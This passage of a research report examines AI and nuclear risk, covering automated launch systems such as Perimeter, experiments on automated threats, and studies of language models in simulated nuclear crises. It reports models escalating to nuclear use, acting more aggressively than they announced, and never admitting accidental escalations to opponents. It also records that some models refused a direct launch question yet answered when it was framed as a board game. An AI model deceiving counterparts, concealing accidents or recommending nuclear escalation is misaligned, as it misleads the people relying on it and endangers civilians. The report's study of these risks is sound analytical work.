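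The claim that AI made the crisis escalate faster is an inference. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that AI-enabled systems "further shorten the fuse", and South Asian Voices (2026) contrasts AI targeting with an older sequence in which governments verified an event and deliberated before acting. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* compares three crises. In 2016, India made a limited ground raid that left days for diplomacy. In 2019, India and Pakistan moved to air combat within two days. In 2025, they used missiles, drones and electronic warfare.

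Yet India took longer each time to respond to the attack that started a crisis with Pakistan: 11 days in 2016, 12 in 2019 and 15 in 2025. The exchanges of strikes that followed became faster and wider, but longer-range missiles and cheap drones are enough to explain that. The rounds of strikes in 2025 were still hours apart, and there is no public evidence that software started any of them. The clearest misunderstanding, on 8 May, came from Pakistan's denial of its own attack. It is just as hard to show that AI kept the fighting limited by making India's strikes more precise.

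The lessons the two sides drew may matter more for the next crisis. Both now think they can escalate conventionally without crossing the nuclear threshold, according to Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026). The red-line reading of the paradox predicts this confidence. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* is sceptical of claims that either government was carefully managing the risk, and describes much of the fighting as improvised. The two countries' nuclear doctrines also differ, as the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* notes. India says it will never use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan intends its arsenal to deter threats at every level of conflict, so a conventional campaign that India considers safe might not look safe to Pakistan.

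### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how a state could use nuclear danger to get its way. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It is easier to believe a threat to do something that might lead to nuclear war, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

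Suppose a government would give up a disputed island to avoid more than a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. To make it give up the island, a rival only has to raise the chance to 3 percent, by moving troops or raising an alert. But the rival faces the same 3 percent, so the contest favours whichever side will tolerate more risk. Strategists compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can prevent the crash.

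Putting a computer in charge of the launch would be a way for a country to give up its ability to back down. The computer would launch even if a war was pointless, unless someone had programmed it not to. Automation would change Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" in two ways. Retaliation would be more certain if the enemy crossed the line, since the machine would be expected to fire, but the machine might also fire when nobody had crossed the line.

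### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked once someone had switched it on. It used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it gave authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

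Most accounts agree that Perimeter could then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the missile forces. But Horowitz notes that people disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some version may still be in service. In the account by Schwartz and Horowitz, a human still takes the last step, so Perimeter automated the transfer of authority more than the decision to fire.

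The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which makes it a poor example of a public, irrevocable commitment, since a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. One possible explanation for the secrecy is that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter also guarded against false alarms from early-warning satellites and radars because it waited for actual explosions.

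Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system. They worry more about a state that invades a neighbour and then threatens automatic retaliation to keep others out. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the country needs its own defensive dead hand, because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave a president too little time to respond.

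### Do automated threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the offensive version in three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin had publicly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one scenario, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would automatically launch a nuclear strike if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

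In the first two experiments, members of the public each read one version. The second experiment omitted a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin", because such strong wording might have exaggerated the effect. In the third, members of the UK Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

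| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
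| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The results are suggestive but inconsistent. The public found the automated threat more believable in both experiments but was significantly less willing to defy it in only one. The members of Parliament did not find it more believable, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Alternatively, politicians who saw both versions may have guessed what the experiment was about, although earlier research suggests this is a smaller problem than it seems.

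Even the automated threat did not make most people want to give in. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 percent still supported using missiles or aircraft. The automated threat also did not significantly increase the public's support for military spending or its opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected such a backlash, but the public was already so hostile to Russia that its attitudes could not harden much further.

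The experiments left out two problems that a real leader would face. The first is convincing the enemy that the system is switched on. In the experiments, participants' own intelligence agencies told them that it was. The second is that a false alarm could endanger the state making the threat. Suppose Russia connected its weapons to a warning system like the one in the earlier example, which gave one false alarm in every 10,000 hours. Over a month, the chance of at least one false alarm, and so of an unprovoked nuclear attack on NATO, would be about 7 percent. Leaders might decide that Estonia was not worth that risk, though a reckless one might accept it in the hope that NATO would give in within days.

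### Which states have reason to automate

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A confident state would gain little from automation and would risk new kinds of failure. A state that expected to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war would have more to gain.

American behaviour fits this. In 2016, the general in charge of the US Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, partly because of its nuclear role. The argument for an American dead hand also fits, since it starts from the fear that a first strike could prevent retaliation.

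Russia fits this pattern less well. It has the world's largest arsenal, with missiles on submarines and trucks as well as in silos, so it should have little need for automation. But it inherited Perimeter and is developing the uncrewed nuclear torpedo Poseidon, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz points to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about the second strike. Perimeter is easier to explain, because Soviet leaders could expect many missiles to survive an attack and still fear that nobody would be left to order their launch.

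China also does not clearly fit the argument that fear of losing an arsenal makes automated retaliation attractive. Some of its strategists have feared that the United States could destroy all of its nuclear weapons, but China's visible response has been to build more missiles, better submarines and an early-warning system, and it has publicly supported human control. It may have found a safer way to restore its confidence that it could retaliate, or it may have automation that outsiders cannot see.

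Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than other states to automate launch. Pakistan has a far smaller arsenal than Russia or China, and its neighbor India has stronger conventional forces. The strikes of May 2025 must have increased Pakistan's concern about its command sites, but there is no public evidence that it has responded by automating launch. North Korea, which has the smallest arsenal of any nuclear state, best fits the prediction. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. But "automatically" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, without a machine being involved.

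These cases cannot settle the matter, because Horowitz has a second explanation for some of them. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may want machines that cannot disobey or join a coup. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies, so their interest in automation could come as easily from fear of the army as from fear of a first strike. The reasoning also risks being circular, because the prediction can never fail if the only sign that a government lacks confidence is that it automates. A fair test would need separate evidence of what leaders believed about their forces before they decided whether to automate.

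### Machine restraint and human delay

Machines might sometimes calm a crisis. CSIS argues that because wars are rare, a program trained on past events would probably treat extra reconnaissance flights as routine instead of predicting an attack. The same tendency could also make it miss a real attack. A program trained on simulated wars might predict an attack from the same flights.

Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier, because governments can lose drones without having to explain deaths to the public. RAND's players reacted much more strongly once people had died. Pakistan's drone raids of May 2025 did little damage in India. But Pakistan at first denied launching any, so the raids could not satisfy Pakistanis who wanted retaliation. After India's strikes on 8 May, some members of Pakistan's elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before.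 RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because risking lives shows commitment.

Horowitz is optimistic mainly because militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open. Those preferences weigh against the temptation to automate threats, which he and Schwartz found in their experiments. A leader might gain from an automated threat and still refuse to build one, because it would take away the choice to stop.

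That choice helped in past crises between India and Pakistan. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes earlier de-escalation to each side's confidence that the other would not force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war. A system that reacts within seconds seems unlikely to build such confidence. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood adds that the two governments do not use their existing channels in a crisis, so they need an outsider to help them back down without losing face. In 2025 that outsider was mainly the United States. The ceasefire began late in the afternoon of 10 May, about 20 hours after Vance called Modi. Faster weapons could remove the pauses between strikes that this kind of diplomacy needs.

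Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 deal under which the American and Soviet navies exchanged information to avoid clashes at sea. States would tell one another about autonomous systems they had deployed and report accidents before a rival mistook them for attacks. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Outsiders cannot observe how much autonomy a weapon has, and a government that blamed a strike on faulty software would have trouble proving it.

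## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models could influence a nuclear crisis by advising officers and leaders. Since 2024, researchers have tried to learn what models might advise by putting them in fictional crises and recording their choices. The results vary widely between studies. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in one study and nearly always did in another.

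In one of the first studies of language models in simulated nuclear crises, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models play invented countries in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

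In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models' answers can be more aggressive. Both report that the answers changed with the details of the scenario. Lamparth's study remains unusual because it compared models with people.

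### Twenty-one games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads (1,944 against 347), and State Beta had a much larger army.

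In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a number for scoring. A limited nuclear strike counted as 450, a threat to destroy cities as 850 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

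He also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

Each model appears 14 times in the results, because a game against itself counts twice. Wins and losses leave out those games.

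| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2, both through accidents | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne calls 450 the threshold of tactical nuclear use. Claude and GPT-5.2 differed by only three appearances at that threshold, which could easily be chance. The models differed more clearly in how closely their moves matched their announcements. Claude's moves matched 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini's moves matched only half the time.

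GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In the nine games without a deadline, it was so cautious that it lost every game against another model, and its game against itself ran for 40 turns with neither side going beyond nuclear signalling. The other 12 games had a deadline, at which the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Even with so few games, chance would rarely produce such a difference. The average level of its moves rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, which was close to the averages of the other two models. Their averages hardly changed between scenarios.

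GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict that it would escalate after showing restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

The deadline may not have caused the change, however, because the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. In one, the model's government would be overthrown if the model lost, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". The prompt for another included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A model that struck first in that game was following its briefing. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.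 Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would separate them.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule. In one of those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, and in the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An agreement to report autonomous incidents, of the kind Horowitz proposes, would depend on governments disclosing such accidents. But the models had a reason not to disclose theirs, since an accidental escalation could win them territory.

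### The 95 percent figure

Much of the press coverage focused on one figure, 95 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave the figure as 20 games out of 21. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the same percentage for nuclear signalling, which is much milder and includes alerts and announcements.

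Both figures appear in Payne's paper, but only the signalling figure can be derived from his tables. The tables show nuclear signalling in 41 of the 42 appearances, so both sides must have signalled in exactly 20 games.

The figure for tactical use appears only in the text. In the tables, 32 of the 42 appearances reached the tactical threshold, which means that between 16 and 20 of the 21 games did, or 76 to 95 percent. The minimum assumes that both sides crossed the threshold in the same games, and the maximum excludes GPT-5.2's game against itself, where neither side crossed it. Payne presumably counted the games directly, so 20 may well be right.

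But that count covers every move numbered 450 or higher, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats rather than uses of nuclear weapons. Three times in the tournament, a model threatened the other side's cities before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. The count may also include accidents, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into the next move up, a limited nuclear strike. Models may therefore have deliberately fired nuclear weapons in somewhat fewer than 20 games.

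An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes a similar complaint about the accidents, which could only raise the level of conflict and caused two of the three all-out wars. It also notes that even the most aggressive model chose moves at or above the tactical threshold at most 11 percent of the time. A 20-turn game gives a model many chances to reach that threshold, so a low rate per move is compatible with a high rate per game. In the tables, GPT-5.2 reached the threshold in 9 of 14 appearances, which does not fit Axios's statement that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations.

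The result is still worrying. A leader who used nuclear weapons in half of all crises would be extraordinarily dangerous, and the models used them in more than half of the simulated ones.

### What the rules rewarded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves. Payne finds this puzzling and "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

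The scoring offers a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear war destroyed some of each side's forces, but deaths did not affect the score. If one side launched an all-out nuclear attack and the other did not, the attacker could win. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to fire a small one.

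The models could not see the numbers, but they saw the territorial balance after every turn and could learn from it what worked. Their briefings also discouraged backing down. Several stated that it would make allies defect or encourage challenges around the world.

The Cuban missile crisis ended with both sides giving something up, which most people would consider far better than a war. Payne's game could not represent such a bargain, since anything one side gained the other lost. Under its rules, Khrushchev would have lost because he withdrew his missiles. GPT-5.2's caution in the games without a deadline counted as failure under the same rules, but it also kept GPT-5.2 from going nuclear in most of them, so a president might prefer a similarly cautious adviser to the winner.

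The briefings may also have shaped the models' apparent personalities by describing Beta's leader as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its "unpredictability is a tool", it was partly playing the character Payne had given it. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same instructions. This is a fair answer about the differences between models, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would be without the role.

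Another objection is that nothing was at stake. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes a comment that models may not understand "stakes" as humans perceive them. Payne thinks that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that a model may lack it. But human wargame players also know that nobody will die. Researchers would need to have people play the same game to find out whether models are unusually aggressive, and Payne's tournament had no human players. TechSpot reports that Payne does not think the study proves that current systems are dangerous.

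In the tournament, nuclear strikes rarely made the opponent back down. Payne gives the rate as 18 percent in his text, but his table of such cases shows 4 out of 28, or 14 percent. A model that recommended a limited strike to force a retreat would usually have been wrong about how another model would respond, though people might respond differently.

### 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the data company Scale AI used a simpler test with far more data. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis or war, and 25 each about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. In one, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, an example of the entanglement problem. The model then recommends one of five responses: not escalating, threatening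 conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

The experts varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences, for example that the danger was existential and that some officials favoured a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers.

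The first three columns of figures below concern the escalation scenarios, and the last concerns the arms control scenarios.

| Model | Threatened nuclear force | Used nuclear force | Gave the same answer all five times | Declined to cooperate on arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |
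| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 percent of the answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. The models very rarely recommended using a nuclear weapon, even when the prompt said others were calling for it. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal.

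The models were also inconsistent. On average, 43 percent of the escalation prompts got the same answer all five times, and 24 percent got a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of receiving that advice at least once, so anyone who already wants to make the threat can keep asking until the model recommends it.

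Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that makes a model's word choices partly random. An agency could reduce the randomness and get nearly the same answer every time, but the officer would then no longer see the other answers the model might have given. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

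The share of nuclear threats and use varied widely with the country the model was advising. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent each for Russia and France, 12 percent for China, 11 percent each for India and Israel, and just under 10 percent for the United States. For GLM, it was 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States.

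Some of these differences make sense, since Pakistan's doctrine allows for nuclear use much earlier than India's. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers given to China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model could also be repeating what newspapers and scholars have written about North Korea, without judging what would serve that country's leaders. This would be a problem if American officers used the model to play the enemy in an exercise, because it could teach them to expect more nuclear threats than they would face.

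The added sentences mattered less. The version that mentioned an existential danger and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

Models declined to cooperate on arms control in 41 to 72 percent of their answers, and restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation. For example, Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons but turned down arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models' advice also varied by country. They declined 82 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 60 percent for the United States, and 30 percent for Germany.

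However, the question was too crude. The models could only accept or reject an agreement, and every prompt included the opinion of a domestic official, such as a warning that a test ban might help rivals. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the prompts with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. Most governments approach arms control this way, so the original figures probably exaggerate the models' hostility to it.

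### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third, so the tests themselves can be compared. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a ten-round game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians or ethics.

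In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when Alpha was already certain to win without a nuclear attack. It reached the tactical threshold in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 launched in at least 83 percent of runs in Touchent's game but recommended nuclear use in 0.8 percent of its benchmark answers.

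The settings explain most of this difference. The benchmark presented realistic situations involving real countries, without keeping score. Touchent's game was designed so that launching was the best move. A model that follows its instructions will look aggressive in Touchent's game and careful in the benchmark, so a percentage from either test is weak evidence of how it would behave in another setting, such as a military headquarters.

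Even rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions in a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic board game. Refusals were also very rare in the benchmark, which addressed the models as advisers on nuclear decisions and recorded only six.

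### Making models more restrained

Touchent's main finding was that the language of the prompt could change how often a model launched. In the scenario where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the runs in English and none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of the English runs and 13 percent of the Japanese ones when Alpha was winning.

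To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 percent of the runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Because the prompt was otherwise identical, a faulty translation cannot explain the difference. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often brought up the harm an attack would do to people, which the prompt had not mentioned. Even in English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the victims of the bomb, may have influenced the models, but nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data.

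Changing the language would be a fragile safety measure. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Portuguese and French made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to launch when Alpha was winning. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. Language seems to affect only some of the models that are already less likely to launch. A real briefing would also mention civilians, which might reduce launches more than changing the language would.

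Training may also make models more restrained. Developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly, which discourages aggressive advice. Payne thinks this explains why GPT-5.2 was cautious and why it tried to limit its targets even when it fired. He thinks the training raised the threshold for nuclear use without ruling it out, so a desperate enough situation could still lead the model to use nuclear weapons. He admits he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a developer who tested a model only in calm scenarios would overestimate its restraint.

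One option suggested by the critique of Payne's accident rule is to give an AI system the power to stop a launch but not to propose one. That would remove the danger of aggressive advice. But a model that answers the same question differently from run to run would be unreliable in that role, and a government might worry that the model would block the retaliation its deterrent depends on.

The companies have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and he leaves open whether they would behave the same way. Each of the three studies used a different version of Claude Sonnet, so the results cannot show whether it has become more restrained. Rerunning the tests would be fairly easy because Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and answers. But developers could train models to do well on published tests, so researchers would also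 need new scenarios.

### From player to adviser

"No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes, and no government intends to give models the job they did in his simulations. A commander's staff would more likely use a model to summarize reports, compare plans or draft a list of options. The model might influence the decision most by leaving options off the list, and a multiple-choice test cannot detect such omissions. It could also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side, but the benchmark included neither option.

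The person reading a model's advice might ignore it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, but they were identifying aircraft, not weighing a nuclear threat. A general might reject a reckless suggestion but accept one that is only slightly too aggressive. If so, the frequent recommendations of nuclear threats in the benchmark would be more worrying than the launches in Touchent's game.

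Jensen and colleagues call for experts to answer the same scenarios, and for studies of people and models working together. Researchers could do the second by adapting Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt use virtual reality to put people into a nuclear crisis and study which forms of retaliation they consider and what information and advice they rely on. Weiner and Kütt collected data in late 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. A new version could give half of the participants a language model's recommendation to see whether it changes what they order.

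## What "human control" of nuclear launch means and who has agreed to it

No government says it wants a machine to order a nuclear strike, and several have promised that a person will always decide. Most of these promises use the words "human control", which the nuclear powers have never jointly defined. The term can be read loosely enough to include a president who approves a program's recommendation without understanding it, or so strictly that American presidents were barely in control even in 1980.

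### Three definitions and a six-minute decision

Engineers describe the use of a weapon as a loop that runs from detecting a target to firing at it. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until a person tells it to, and "on the loop" if it will fire unless a person stops it. Air defence crews sometimes work on the loop, because missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Most definitions of "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, require that the person understands the situation, has time to think, has a real alternative and bears responsibility for the result.

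Suppose a president has six minutes to decide how to respond to a possible attack. One program has combined satellite and radar data and estimates a 97 percent chance that the attack is real. Another has summarized the intelligence, and a third has drafted three options, all of them nuclear strikes. The officers on the call are reading the same screens, and the president chooses the smallest strike.

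A human was in the loop, because no missile would have fired without the president's order. That would still be true if the president had had 30 seconds, or if the 97 percent had come from a software fault. With a human on the loop, the system would launch at the end of the six minutes unless the president cancelled. The difference matters most if the president freezes or the line goes dead, because only the on-the-loop system would then start a nuclear war. Submarines could still retaliate if the country failed to launch in time, but nobody can recall a missile fired by mistake.

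The president did not have meaningful control, because nobody on the call could check the 97 percent against anything except the program's own output, and the options did not include waiting. But this definition also rules out decisions made without AI. In 1980, President Carter would have had a few minutes to choose from a set of prepared strikes, based on a briefing from officers who relied on computers. If control requires time to think, it is hard to reconcile with launching under attack, whatever software the warning centre uses. A government could do more to meet the strict definition by giving up launch under attack than by removing AI.

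A rough measure of human control is the share of the software's errors that the person catches. If the software wrongly reports an attack with probability f, and the person catches a share c of these errors, the chance that a false report gets past the person is f(1 − c). In the flight simulator experiment, students rejected wrong advice about 35 percent of the time. At that rate, about 65 of every 100 false reports would get through, compared with one if the person caught 99 percent, even though both arrangements have a human in the loop. Nobody knows what c would be for a president, and automation bias could make it low.

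### What a rule about the final decision leaves open

A promise that a person will make the final decision does not restrict what produces the warning or who writes the list of options. It also doesn't specify who that person is, so if a government has delegated authority in advance, the decision may fall to a submarine captain or an officer in a bunker. The Soviet Perimeter system, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, kept a person at the last step, so it would comply with such a promise.

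Such a promise also does not settle when the person must decide. A leader could order in peacetime that a computer launch the missiles if an explosion destroys the capital, and then claim to have made the decision personally. To exclude this, the rule would have to require a person to decide after the attack has begun, based on the facts of that attack.

The rule does not cover conventional weapons. An autonomous underwater drone that sank a missile submarine would not break any promise about nuclear launch, though the country that lost it might think a disarming strike had started.

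The public commitments differ in how many of these gaps they close.

| Commitment | States | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 statement | United States, Britain, France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Published joint statement |
| November 2024 affirmation | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by the two leaders |
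| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states in favour | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems | UN resolution, not legally binding |
| September 2026 agreement | United States, China | No rule on control; it sets up a channel for AI incidents | Announced by both governments |
| November 2026 understanding | United States, China | "Major military actions" | Described by the US treasury secretary |

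The 2022 wording is the strongest of the governments' own pledges because it covers the information that reaches the leader as well as the order itself. On a plain reading, it would require people to control all three programs in the example. But the statement does not define "critical", and "human control and involvement" might mean only that an officer looks at the output before passing it on.

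The United States repeated the pledge after its change of government. In October 2025, under Trump, it joined Britain and France in reaffirming the pledge at the UN, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

The affirmation by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 is narrower because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could comply while machines did all the assessment. It matters mainly because China joined it. China has refused for years to discuss limits on its arsenal while the American and Russian ones are so much larger, but a promise about who decides does not require it to reveal or give up any warheads.

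### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, written by Mexico. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) "demands" human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This comes closer than the 2024 wording to ruling out a computer with standing orders. The resolution has no legal force, despite the word "demands", and it creates no inspectors or new forum.

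The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

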